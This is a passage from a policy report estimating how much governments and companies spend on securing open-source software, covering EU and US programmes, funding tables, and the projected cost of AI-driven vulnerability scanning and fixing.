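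The higher figure may include research and administration that the lower one, €190 million, leaves out. The lower figure may also include some overheads, such as payments to the intermediaries themselves. It averages about €112,000 per project, more than twice NLnet's usual limit for a first grant, though some projects did get further grants and other intermediaries may have made larger awards. The lower figure is still safer to use, since it is recent and comes from the body that provided the money. It comes to roughly €24 million a year over about eight years, somewhat more than the Sovereign Tech Fund's budget.

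NGI aimed to give Europeans alternatives to the products of large technology companies, so most of that money did not go towards securing code that people already used. A study by the consulting firm Gartner found that 57 percent of NGI's projects offered an alternative to something on the market. A new messaging program, for example, may protect its users' privacy well, but it doesn't fix flaws in existing software such as PHP.

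There is no obvious breakdown of how much went to security, so any estimate is partly a guess. The same study found that 30 percent of projects helped with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software. If those projects each received the average amount, they received about €57 million in total. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because a project can help firms comply with the law without finding or fixing security flaws, for example by listing a product's components. Audits, fixes and other hardening seem more likely to have received 5 to 15 percent of the funding, or about €10 million to €30 million since 2018.

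NGI is ending, and its last current projects are due to finish by 2027. Its successor, the Open Internet Stack, is supposed to collect open-source programs into a shared catalogue and help people adopt them. The Commission has put €41.3 million into three calls for 2026 and 2027, so spending will continue at a similar rate. The calls cover European alternatives to existing software, support for their growth, and virtual worlds. Some projects may secure old code, but that isn't the calls' main purpose.

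### Audits and bounties under EU-FOSSA

The EU has also paid directly for security work, in much smaller amounts. After Heartbleed, the European Parliament provided €1 million for a pilot project, EU-FOSSA (Free and Open Source Software Auditing). The Commission made an inventory of the open-source software that EU institutions used and asked the public which programs to audit. In 2016 auditors examined KeePass, which stores passwords, and the Apache HTTP Server, which delivers web pages. They found no critical flaws in either.

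A finding like that helps the people who rely on the software, but two audits are a poor return on a €1 million pilot, even allowing for the inventory. Alpha-Omega got 60 or more for a similar sum in 2025, though the audits probably differed a lot in depth, and the Commission was doing this for the first time.

The follow-up project, EU-FOSSA 2, had a budget of €2.6 million and turned to bug bounties. In January 2019, it began offering up to about €850,000 in total for flaws in some 15 open-source programs that the EU institutions used, including the VLC media player, the file compressor 7-Zip and PuTTY, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. VLC's developers fixed more security flaws in their June 2019 release than in any earlier one, and they credited the EU's bounties. That suggests the flaws had been there for some time and that few people had been looking.

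In 2022 the Commission offered another €200,000 for finding flaws in five programs, including LibreOffice and Mastodon. Finders who also supplied a fix could get a 20 percent bonus, which is a small incentive when writing the fix takes longer than finding the flaw.

EU-FOSSA and the later bounties had combined budgets of less than €4 million over about eight years. The Sovereign Tech Fund's 2023 budget alone was three times as large.

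### What the EU has proposed

Supporters of the German fund want the EU to copy it on a larger scale. *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, a July 2025 paper by Gates, Tridgell and colleagues, proposed an EU Sovereign Tech Fund of at least €350 million over seven years. That is at least €50 million a year, about three times the German fund's 2025 budget, though the EU's economy is more than four times the size of Germany's. The money would pay for maintenance and security, and for mapping which projects Europe depends on.

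OpenForum Europe, the Brussels think tank that led the study, repeated the request in its *Public Letter* (2026) to the Commission's leadership. By May 2026, the letter had 50 signatories, including companies that rely heavily on open-source code, such as Mercedes-Benz, and companies that sell products and services around it, such as Red Hat and SUSE. GitHub, which helped fund the study, also signed.

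These companies would gain if taxpayers paid to maintain their dependencies, and it is reasonable to ask why Mercedes-Benz needs public money to maintain the libraries in its cars. SAP, a German software company, argues in a foreword to the study that firms may look after their own interests and neglect the less visible upkeep that everyone needs. That is a sound reason for public funding, and also a reason to collect some of the money from the firms that benefit most. Gates and colleagues leave room for contributions from industry.

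They consider two ways to set up the fund. The EU could create a new central body and fund it from its next long-term budget. This would probably raise the most money, but it requires legislation. Alternatively, member states could pool their money in a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a kind of joint organisation that EU law already allows. This would be easier to start and could keep more of the German fund's flexibility, but its income would depend on how much each country volunteered.

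The EU's next long-term budget runs from 2028 to 2034, so a central fund could hardly pay anyone before 2028. However, a suitable consortium already exists. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands initiated the Digital Commons consortium, which the EU established in October 2025. It can sign contracts and receive both national and EU funding. Those governments could use it to fund open-source security before the new EU budget begins, but they would have to find the money in their own budgets.

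In June 2026, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) estimated that all the measures in the strategy would require €2 billion over seven years. The Commission wrote that this sum "will need to be mobilised by the public and private sectors", but did not say how much would come from each. Most of the EU's part would come from a budget that member states and the European Parliament have yet to settle.

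The €2 billion is also supposed to cover much besides security, including help for start-ups, training, alternatives to American office software, and open social networks. One target is at least 30 million active users of open-source collaboration tools, messaging and secure email by 2030. The strategy's measures for maintaining and securing code include an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support essential components, and a list of the open-source software on which Europe is most dangerously dependent. The EU would also keep copies of critical code and packages in case it lost access to the originals.

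The Maintenance Instrument is the part most like the German fund, but the Commission has not given it a budget. The €350 million that OpenForum Europe requested for it would be 17.5 percent of the €2 billion. The Commission intends to measure what share of the software on its list of critical dependencies gets support. That would show whether the money was reaching the code that matters most, which is hard to tell from a count of projects funded.

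The Commission briefly mentions that it wants to promote AI in "experimental settings" for finding and fixing flaws in open-source code. The plan is cautious, given how many serious flaws AI models had already found by then.

The Commission reports having allocated €800 million to open source under its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. Unlike the €2 billion, this is actual funding, but very little of it seems to have been for security, so counting it all as security spending would overstate the EU's contribution many times over. The total includes NGI, AI models, open designs for computer chips, and Simpl, a €156 million project for sharing data and computing power. The Commission concedes that the funding lacked a strategic focus on sustaining projects in the long term.

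### CISA and the CVE catalogue

The United States has no direct counterpart to the Sovereign Tech Fund. The agency with the most obvious responsibility for open-source security is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services such as power and water. It publishes advice, warns organisations about flaws that attackers are using, and helps people who find flaws coordinate the release of fixes with software makers. CISA spends the money for this work on its staff and contractors, and doesn't appear to have a regular programme that pays maintainers to work on their code.

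Maintainers benefit from some of what CISA buys, above all the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each publicly known vulnerability in the catalogue has its own number. Without these numbers, the same flaw might be described differently in a distributor's notice, a hospital's scanning tool and a news report, and the hospital could not be sure it had installed the right patch. CISA pays for the catalogue, and MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it. The catalogue also covers commercial software, so only part of the cost counts as support for open source.

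Companies and governments all over the world use the catalogue, but one customer pays for most of its central operation. Many of the projects in it have the same weakness. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract about a day before it would have lapsed. The catalogue kept running, but it was briefly unclear who would assign numbers to new flaws the following week.

Members of Congress have since sought to write CISA's responsibility for the catalogue into law through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. A legal duty would make it harder for CISA to drop the programme by accident or to save money, but it would not guarantee any particular sum, because Congress normally decides on spending in separate bills. Officials warned that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability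 to adapt, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. That concern is reasonable, because AI is increasing the number of reports so quickly.

### Prizes and research grants

The largest identifiable US payment related to open-source security is probably the prize money for the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in August 2023. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers tested these systems by planting flaws in real open-source programs.

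DARPA paid out $29.5 million in three stages. Seven small companies received $1 million each to help them take part. The top seven teams in the August 2024 semifinal received $2 million each. In the final a year later, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The total is more than Alpha-Omega had reported granting in its first four years.

The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which were a bonus, since DARPA was paying for the technology. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source so that maintainers and security companies could use them, and DARPA set aside a further $1.4 million to help apply them to important software.

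A prize is a good way to fund something that may turn out to be impossible, because the sponsor pays the most to the teams that succeed. Maintenance is different because everyone knows it can be done, and someone has to keep doing it. The maintainers whose programs DARPA used in the competition got bug reports and, in some cases, patches, but almost all of the $29.5 million went to the teams that built the tools.

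The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, comes closer to paying open-source maintainers. One of its programmes helps create organisations around open-source work that began in research. Another, Safe-OSE, offers grants of up to $1.5 million over two years to make existing projects safer. An award of that size would have been among the largest at Alpha-Omega or the Sovereign Tech Fund. But Safe-OSE is small and open to projects from many fields, including scientific tools that few companies depend on.

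Government money can also come with terms that a project won't accept. The Python Software Foundation, which has a budget of about $5 million a year, applied to Safe-OSE for $1.5 million to build tools that would automatically check every new package uploaded to PyPI for signs of malicious code. NSF recommended the project, but the terms required the foundation to affirm that it would not run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The foundation understood this to apply to everything it did, and the government could have demanded back money already spent. The foundation withdrew in October 2025.

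In January 2026, Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security. That matched the amount the foundation had given up, but it had spent months on the application, and few projects are well known enough to replace the money so quickly.

### Gold Eagle

The US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, in response to the large number of flaws found by AI. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and it opened on July 14. According to the law firm Steptoe, its leaders include the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the defence and homeland security secretaries, and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

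Gold Eagle is supposed to collect the flaws that companies and agencies find, check which are real, decide which are most urgent, and help get patches to those who need them. It is also meant to stop different organisations from scanning the same code. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The launch came 11 weeks after the president's order.

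Fewer duplicate reports would help teams such as those at Linux and PHP. PHP's team handled about 100 fruitless reports. If each took two hours, which is only a guess, the team spent about 200 hours on them, or five weeks of one person's working time. A clearinghouse that removed half of them would save the team two and a half weeks without paying it anything. Across hundreds of projects, such savings could be worth more than many of the grants described above.

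This only works if people send their findings to Gold Eagle first, and some may be reluctant because a collection of unfixed flaws is a tempting target for thieves. At the launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, which agency would manage daily operations, or how the clearinghouse would fit in with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The NSA's involvement may put off others, particularly outside the United States, because the NSA also uses undisclosed flaws to spy on foreign computers.

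Gold Eagle mainly coordinates. It doesn't order companies to fix flaws, and it doesn't seem to pay maintainers to fix them. The White House (2026) announced that partners had built the system with "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", and it mentioned no new money. The employees who run it must therefore come from other work or run it in addition to their existing work. Their time is a contribution, but it is hard to value, and much of it might have gone to related security work anyway.

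Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help a hospital with 300 patches waiting and time to install 20, but it would help less with a flaw that has no patch. Congress doesn't appear to have voted any money since Gold Eagle's launch to run the clearinghouse or to pay for the fixes it coordinates.

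## What do the payments add up to, and what did they buy?

In 2025, companies and governments paid roughly $16 million to $27 million to secure open-source software, counting only publicly recorded cash payments. The range is wide mainly because nobody records how much of the German and EU money went to security.

### Counting rules

The total counts money that has reached projects. Most funders publish awards but not payments, so it often uses awards instead. Pledged money counts only once it has been awarded or paid to a project. The $30 million that six companies pledged in 2022 therefore isn't added to the total, although some of it probably went to Alpha-Omega and is counted in its grants.

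General development doesn't count either, which leaves out most donations to bodies like the PHP Foundation. Grants from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency are harder to sort. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) covers 44 grants by the agency and 24 by OpenSSF, based on their published descriptions. Security was a main reason for 23 of the 24 OpenSSF grants and 19 of the 44 German ones (43 percent). On a looser test, ten of the 68 grants had nothing to do with security, so at least 34 of the 44 German grants (77 percent) had some connection to it. One German grant of €450,000 went towards better documentation for a JavaScript library. The percentages are shares of grants, not of money, but they are the best available guide.

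Cash and services stay separate, so Google's computing for OSS-Fuzz is outside the total.

This report counts each grant once, under its original funder. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency funded the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, and the foundation had OSTIF arrange audits. The same money could appear in three organisations' accounts before reaching a security firm. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives $2.8 million for the year, from ten funders. About $500,000 came from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation's home for cloud software. The Sovereign Tech Agency supplied $642,000 over 2024 and 2025. Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on audits in 2025, but it is unclear how much of that passed through OSTIF. Depending on the overlap, other funders supplied between $0.4 million and $2.0 million.

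Totals also depend on when grants are counted. OpenSSF put Alpha-Omega's 2024 grants at nearly $6 million, while Alpha-Omega reported $4.5 million. The gap is probably because Alpha-Omega had just switched from counting money when it was paid out to counting it when recipients used it. By the new method, Alpha-Omega had granted nearly $8.6 million by the end of 2024 and about $15.6 million by the end of 2025. In March 2026 it reported a total of "over $20 million", about $4.4 million more, most of which recipients had probably not yet used.

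### The combined table

Everything in the table is cash except the row marked "in kind". The last column converts euros at $1.10.

| Programme and payers | Years | Pledged or budgeted | Paid or awarded | Recent yearly rate | Share for security | Counted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative (technology companies) | From 2014 | $3.9 million or more | $0.5 million traceable | None | Nearly all | 0 |
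| OpenSSF plan (six companies) | From 2022 | Over $30 million | Unclear | Unclear | All | Only through other rows |
| Alpha-Omega (Google, Microsoft, AWS) | From 2022 | Part of $12.5 million for 2026 onwards | About $15.6 million by end of 2025 | $7 million | Nearly all | $7.0 million |
| OpenSSF technical grants (members) | 2024–2025 | Unclear | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | Nearly all | $0.7 million |
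| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund (GitHub and partners) | From 2025 | $1.9 million | Most of it | About $1 million | Nearly all | $0.8–1.4 million |
| CNCF audits | To 2025 | Unclear | Over $3 million | $0.5 million | All | $0.5 million |
| Other funders of OSTIF audits | 2025 | Unclear | $0.4–2.0 million | Same | All | $0.4–2.0 million |
| OSS-Fuzz rewards (Google) | From 2017 | Unclear | Over $0.6 million by 2023 | $0.1 million | All | $0.1 million |
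| OSS-Fuzz computing (Google, in kind) | From 2016 | None | No published price | Perhaps $2 million | All | Not cash |
| Internet Bug Bounty (software companies) | 2012–2026 | Unclear | Over $1.5 million | $0.1 million | All | $0.1 million |
| Sovereign Tech Fund (Germany) | From 2022 | €49 million to 2025 | Over €24.6 million by June 2025 | €10–13 million | 43–77% | $4.7–11.0 million |
| Next Generation Internet (EU) | From 2018 | Unclear | About €190 million | €24 million | 5–15% | $1.3–4.0 million |
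| EU-FOSSA and later bounties (EU) | To 2022 | Under €4 million | Unclear | None | All | 0 |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | $29.5 million | One-off | Tools, not upstream fixes | Not counted |
| Total | | | | | | $15.6–26.8 million |

Companies and foundations account for $9.6 million to $11.8 million of the total, and governments for $6.0 million to $15.0 million. The low figure for GitHub counts only the $6,000 that each of 138 projects received during its course, and the high figure counts the full $10,000. Some of this money is new. OpenSSF gave only $100,000 in technical grants in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

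The most debatable omission from the table is DARPA's prizes. Including the $8.5 million that DARPA paid to the winners of the 2025 final would bring the high total to about $35 million. The table also leaves out the CVE catalogue, the National Science Foundation's grants, and OpenSSF's own staff and courses, so the true total is somewhat higher. It would still be small compared with the $292 million that the Linux Foundation took in during 2024, most of it for other purposes. The Apache Software Foundation, which is home to Log4j, took in $2.4 million, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

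### The working time of company employees

Companies contribute far more by letting employees work on open-source code during paid hours. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues) estimated that organisations worldwide contribute $7.7 billion a year in time and money.

The researchers ran an online survey from June to October 2024, mostly through Linux Foundation and GitHub mailing lists, and got 501 responses. Only 159 contained enough information to price the organisation's contribution. To value labour, the researchers multiplied the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time they spend on it, then by 1,920 hours a year and $45 an hour. The 159 organisations' contributions came to $1.7 billion, 86 percent of it labour. The median organisation contributed about $520,000, including the equivalent of four full-time developers.

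Big contributors were more likely to answer, so simply scaling up the answers would have overstated the total. It would have given $225 billion, about as much as all software developers in the United States earn. Instead, the researchers counted 21,399 organisations whose employees had made at least five changes to public GitHub projects in a year, and reweighted the answers to match that population's mix of large and small contributors. Other reasonable assumptions gave totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

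Even that range may be too narrow. One respondent accounted for roughly half of the labour value in the sample. The survey also asked directly for total hours, and the 47 organisations that could answer reported work worth $9.1 million in total, or about $194,000 each. The researchers' preferred method gave an average of $12.9 million. The largest companies may be the least able to add up their hours, which could explain some of the gap, but the two results differ so much that the $7.7 billion could be wrong by several times.

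The researchers put no dollar figure on security. They asked what kinds of code contributions organisations make, and security audits were 6 percent of the answers, compared with 19 percent each for bug reports and new features. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) describes this as 6 percent saying that comprehensive audits are a priority, but the question was about what organisations do. The 6 percent is a share of answers rather than of money, and some bug reports and maintenance are security work too, so 6 percent of $7.7 billion, or about $460 million, is not a sound estimate of security spending.

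The poll mentioned earlier is a better clue. In it, the Linux Foundation's stakeholders put their own spending on open-source security at more than $110 million a year, which is four to seven times the total in the table and about 1.4 percent of $7.7 billion. Companies' unpriced work on security is therefore probably worth more than all the funding programmes combined.

But companies choose where that work goes. When asked where they contribute code, organisations named projects they manage (38 percent of answers) slightly more often than upstream dependencies (34 percent). Similarly, of the $162 million in cash whose destination respondents could identify, 57 percent went to contractors and only 4 percent directly to maintainers. A small library that no employer has adopted may get neither labour nor money.

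### Cost per audit, engineer and flaw

OSTIF's reports allow the most direct comparison because they give money, audits and findings together. In the table below, the German agency's figures come from OSTIF (2026), the CNCF's from OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026), and those for OSTIF as a whole from its annual report. The last row overlaps with the other two.

| Payer | Spending | Audits | Per audit | Per finding | Per critical or high finding |
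|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | $642,000 | 9 | $71,000 | $9,700 | $107,000 |
| CNCF, 2025 | $500,000 | 13, some unfinished | $38,000 | $4,500 | $38,000 |
| All OSTIF funders, 2025 | $2.8 million | 24 published | $117,000 | $12,100 | $175,000 |

Alpha-Omega's audits cost much less, at about $20,000 each, but many of them were probably narrower. The price of an audit depends mostly on how much code the auditors read and how closely. The average price also depends on what counts as an audit. OSTIF's *2024* (2025), a review of that year, lists 60 audits for $1.85 million, or about $31,000 each. The 2025 average is nearly four times as high, but the two aren't comparable, because the 60 included unfinished work and 25 light reviews of AI projects, while the 24 audits from 2025 were finished and published.

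Only about one finding in ten is critical or high in severity, whoever pays, so a programme can cut its cost per finding by reporting more trivial ones. OSTIF's own figure for 2024 was $3,700, which counted both repaired flaws and new testing tools. OSTIF compared that with $4.88 million, IBM's estimate of what an exploited vulnerability costs. The comparison would be fair only if every flaw would otherwise have led to a breach, and most flaws never do.

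Counts of fixed flaws also have problems. OSTIF reports on its website that developers have fixed over 98 percent of its 2025 findings. In its annual report, it gives 100 percent for the 50 findings of medium severity or above and 80 percent for the 181 less severe ones, or 84 percent overall. Developers may have fixed more flaws between the two counts. The two sources agree on the serious flaws, which matter most.

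Some of the best results barely show up in such counts. Auditors who examined curl's code for HTTP/3, a newer way of carrying web traffic, reported two minor observations and no real flaws. The audit therefore looks like a failure by cost per flaw, but the code may simply have been good. At LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs, the German money paid for work that repaired broken fuzzing and more than doubled the code it covered, from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines. The benefit will come from flaws that the fuzzers find later. A count of Quarkslab's findings in PHP would also leave out the memory-cap flaw, although the audit led indirectly to the first signs of it.

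A low bug count can also mean that the tool is weak at finding bugs. Alpha-Omega took the few bugs that OpenRefactory reported in 2024 as a sign that open-source projects were "remarkably secure", but AI models have since made that conclusion hard to believe.

The cost of an engineer is easier to estimate than the results. Alpha-Omega spent $2.86 million in 2024, or 63 percent of its grants, on security staff at ten organisations. That averaged $286,000 per organisation, but less per engineer, since the Rust Foundation, for one, employed two. Node.js's engineer helped the project deal with 34 vulnerability reports from a single month. Python's engineer wrote guides that the Linux kernel project used when it took over assigning its own CVE numbers. Those guides may have done more good than dozens of fixes, but they would not appear in a table of flaws.

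DARPA's competition is the extreme case. The finalists' systems cost $152 per task, but dividing the full $29.5 million by the 72 flaws they found gives about $410,000 per flaw. A funder can't use either figure to estimate what the next flaw would cost, because the first excludes development and the maintainers' time, while the second includes the full cost of inventing the tools, as if they were only for one contest.

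### Does funding make projects more secure?

The payments improved security in at least one narrow sense. Auditors found serious flaws and developers fixed them, so nobody can use those flaws against an updated system. It is much harder to show that funded projects end up safer than they would have been without the money.

The main study is *O$$ Security* (2024), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. It took the 1,000 most popular packages from each of PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, and checked whether each project had any of six kinds of general funding, such as GitHub sponsorship or Open Collective donations. It then compared the projects' scores from Scorecard, an automated OpenSSF tool that grades security practices from zero to ten. Scorecard checks, for example, whether a project uses fuzzing and publishes a policy for handling vulnerabilities.

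Python projects with certain kinds of funding scored about a point higher than those without. On npm, only two kinds of funding were associated with better scores. Funded projects there were less likely to follow some practices, such as using tools that keep dependencies up to date. Projects with several funders tended to do better in both registries.

This is weak evidence that money improves security, and the researchers acknowledge most of the reasons. They looked at a single point in time, and a well-run project is more likely to have both sponsors and good security practices. They recorded whether a project had funding, not how much, so $50 a month could count the same as a salary. Scorecard also measures security practices rather than vulnerabilities, so an audit that removed ten serious vulnerabilities might leave a project's score unchanged.

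Tidelift, a company that collects money from businesses and pays maintainers, followed projects over time, which is a better design. The scores of 26 projects rose over 20 months, while those of a comparison group stayed flat or fell. But Tidelift was paying the maintainers to raise parts of that score, and it isn't clear how it chose the comparison group. The result shows that maintainers respond to payment. More than half of them were neutral about continuing the work without pay or unlikely to continue, which suggests that gains may fade when a grant ends. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* covers a Tidelift survey that had a similar result, but the maintainers were describing their own work, and Tidelift's business is arranging these payments.

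*A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) reviews this research. It reports that bug bounties help mature projects and advises funders to pair security money with money for general upkeep.

The funders have not shown how much their payments improved security. Ruohonen and colleagues found nothing on the Sovereign Tech Agency's website about whether it evaluates projects after they finish, and they quote OpenSSF describing its own evaluation as "largely anecdotal". Alpha-Omega has since written that "we now have proof" that paying people turns money into security. Its examples show that paid people did valuable work, but not how much of it would have happened anyway or whether attackers now find it harder to break in.

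None of these studies convincingly establishes cause and effect, and there seems to be no randomised trial, though one would be feasible. The German fund gets several times more proposals than it can pay for, so it could draw lots among those it rates about equally and later run the same AI model over the code of the winners and losers. If the winners' code had clearly fewer serious flaws, that would be better evidence that funding improves security than anything funders have now.

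## What would AI-driven hardening cost, and why within a year?

Using AI to find and fix flaws in the 10,000 most important open-source projects would probably cost between $200 million and a few billion dollars. Companies and governments paid at most about $27 million for open-source security in 2025, so even the low end would be at least seven times that. Most of the money would pay people to check and fix flaws, because AI models now find them much faster than people can do that work.

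### Earlier estimates and proposals

One public estimate of the cost of fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software has a median of about $1.9 billion, a mean of about $140 billion, and a 90 percent interval from $31 million to $168 billion. An AI drafted the underlying model, and the person who published it adjusted the result.

Estimates like this multiply several uncertain quantities, such as the amount of code and the computing needed per line. If three of them could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The top of this estimate's interval is more than 5,000 times the bottom.

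The mean is far above the median because a few extreme outcomes pull it up. If nine of ten equally likely outcomes cost $2 billion and the tenth costs $700 billion, the median is $2 billion but the mean is about $72 billion.

A lognormal curve, which people often use for quantities like this, shows the same effect. On such a curve, costing ten times the median is as likely as costing a tenth of it. Take the curve that puts 5 percent of outcomes below $31 million and 5 percent above $168 billion. Its median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

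√($31 million × $168 billion) ≈ $2.3 billion

The spread of the curve, σ, is ln(168 billion ÷ 31 million) ÷ (2 × 1.645), or about 2.61. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about 30, which gives roughly $69 billion. Only about one outcome in ten costs that much or more. The published mean is twice this one, so the model behind it must give even more weight to extreme outcomes.

The median is more useful for planning, because a funder can stop when further fixes are no longer worth their cost, so nobody would pay the $168 billion.

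The estimate's author thinks it is probably too low. It leaves out the cost of setting up the project, paying supervisors and reviewers, and running tests. It also leaves out complicated flaws that arise only when different programs interact.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made two proposals with budgets in August 2025. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) asks for $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry. Open-source code would get $1.4 billion of that: $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. This money would pay for intensive AI scans, patches, and people to check both and contact maintainers. The other $1 billion would fund AI tools for the people who defend hospitals, power plants and other essential services.

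IFP based the $1.4 billion on sums it thought would attract talent to the field, not on a count of projects or flaws, and wrote that the plan could be larger or smaller. The figure is weak evidence of what the work would cost, but it does show how far actual funding fell short of what supporters wanted. The joint donation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026 was about 4 percent of the $300 million proposed for that year.

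IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes instead to remove a whole class of flaws. In the older languages C and C++, a program can easily read or write memory it shouldn't, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. Such mistakes account for around 70 percent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, has strict rules about memory and rejects most code that breaks them before it runs. IFP wants a new nonprofit to use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important libraries in Rust before 2030. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, or $1 a line, and about 70 percent of that would pay for expert staff.

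IFP estimates that the rewrite would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The average vulnerability therefore costs $27,000, including the fix. To reach $2 billion, the 100 million lines would have to contain about 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines. That is several times the rate recent AI scans have found. But $4.8 million may be far too low for a flaw in a library that thousands of organisations use.

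Rewriting software in Rust is probably good value over a decade, but it can't meet a one-year deadline. Maintainers and users also have to adopt the new versions, and some maintainers don't know Rust. Rust code can still have memory flaws, because programmers can switch off some of its protections where a program has to access hardware directly.

### The cost of scanning

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. The cost of a scan is the number of lines of code, multiplied by the tokens used per line and the price per token. A line is only about ten tokens long, but a model searching for flaws can use hundreds of times that many, because it reads the same file many times, writes out its reasoning and runs tests.

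DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge provides a good public figure for the cost of analysing a large amount of code. In the 2025 final, seven automated systems analysed 54 million lines. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that they had six hours for each task on a recent change and 12 hours for each task on a whole codebase. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total cost as $359,000, with $82,000 for language models and the rest for other computing. That is about two-thirds of a cent per line for all seven systems, or an average of about a tenth of a cent per line for each.

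The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average but missed nine of the 63 planted flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Real code also contains accidental flaws that are harder to recognise.

Anthropic has spent much more per project with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the likeliest. Each copy reads the code, runs the program to test for suspected flaws, and either reports a flaw or stops without finding one. Another copy then checks whether each reported flaw is real and important enough to pursue.

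About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the internet. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that processes video, cost about $10,000.

Academic researchers have reported far lower costs. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system that found 19 unknown memory flaws in seven projects for $300 in total, with a median of $42 per project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that one existing tool cost $173 per project on average, and still called such methods too expensive for large codebases. Much of the saving comes from analysing less code. In *OpenAnt* (2026), analysing every function would have cost about $23,700, but skipping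 the functions that an attacker's input can't reach cut the cost by more than 96 percent.

*Antiproof* (2026) puts the cost of a scan comparable to Anthropic's at under $612 and reports reproducing the OpenBSD flaw for 46 cents. Rediscovering a published flaw is easier than finding it first, but prices this low still suggest that $20,000 per project is near the top of the range.

Suppose a funder wants to scan the 10,000 critical projects that Alpha-Omega hopes to reach, and that they average 200,000 lines. The average is a guess. Antiproof's 50 projects averaged 2.7 million lines, but they were unusually large, and many widely used packages have only a few thousand. If the scan uses 2,000 tokens per line at $5 per million tokens, which are also guesses, it costs one cent a line:

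2 billion lines × 2,000 tokens × $5 per million tokens = $20 million

That is $2,000 per project, or ten times as much per line as each system in DARPA's final spent. The scans would take 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI was already subsidising about five times as many tokens for scans of open-source and private code in June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open source projects less of a security bargain*. A single large AI company could therefore pay for the scanning. Even at $20,000 per project, it would cost $200 million.

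### The cost of checking and fixing

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 23 per project. The rate is similar in Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that helped PHP. Trail of Bits, a security firm working on it, counts 2,036 reports in 70 codebases, or 29 each. Antiproof's scan flagged one candidate per 7,700 lines, which would mean about 260,000 in 2 billion lines. A reasonable guess is therefore 250,000 findings, or 25 per project. It could be too high, because the projects scanned so far are probably larger than average, or too low, because newer models find more.

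Someone has to check each finding. Patch the Planet gives every codebase one engineer for a week, according to Trail of Bits, which works out at less than an hour and a half per report, including work on patches. Alpha-Omega's engineers were expected to get through about 11 findings a week, or one every 3.6 hours. Four hours is a cautious middle figure. An engineer might cost $150 an hour, or about $290,000 a year, including overheads:

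250,000 findings × 4 hours × $150 = $150 million

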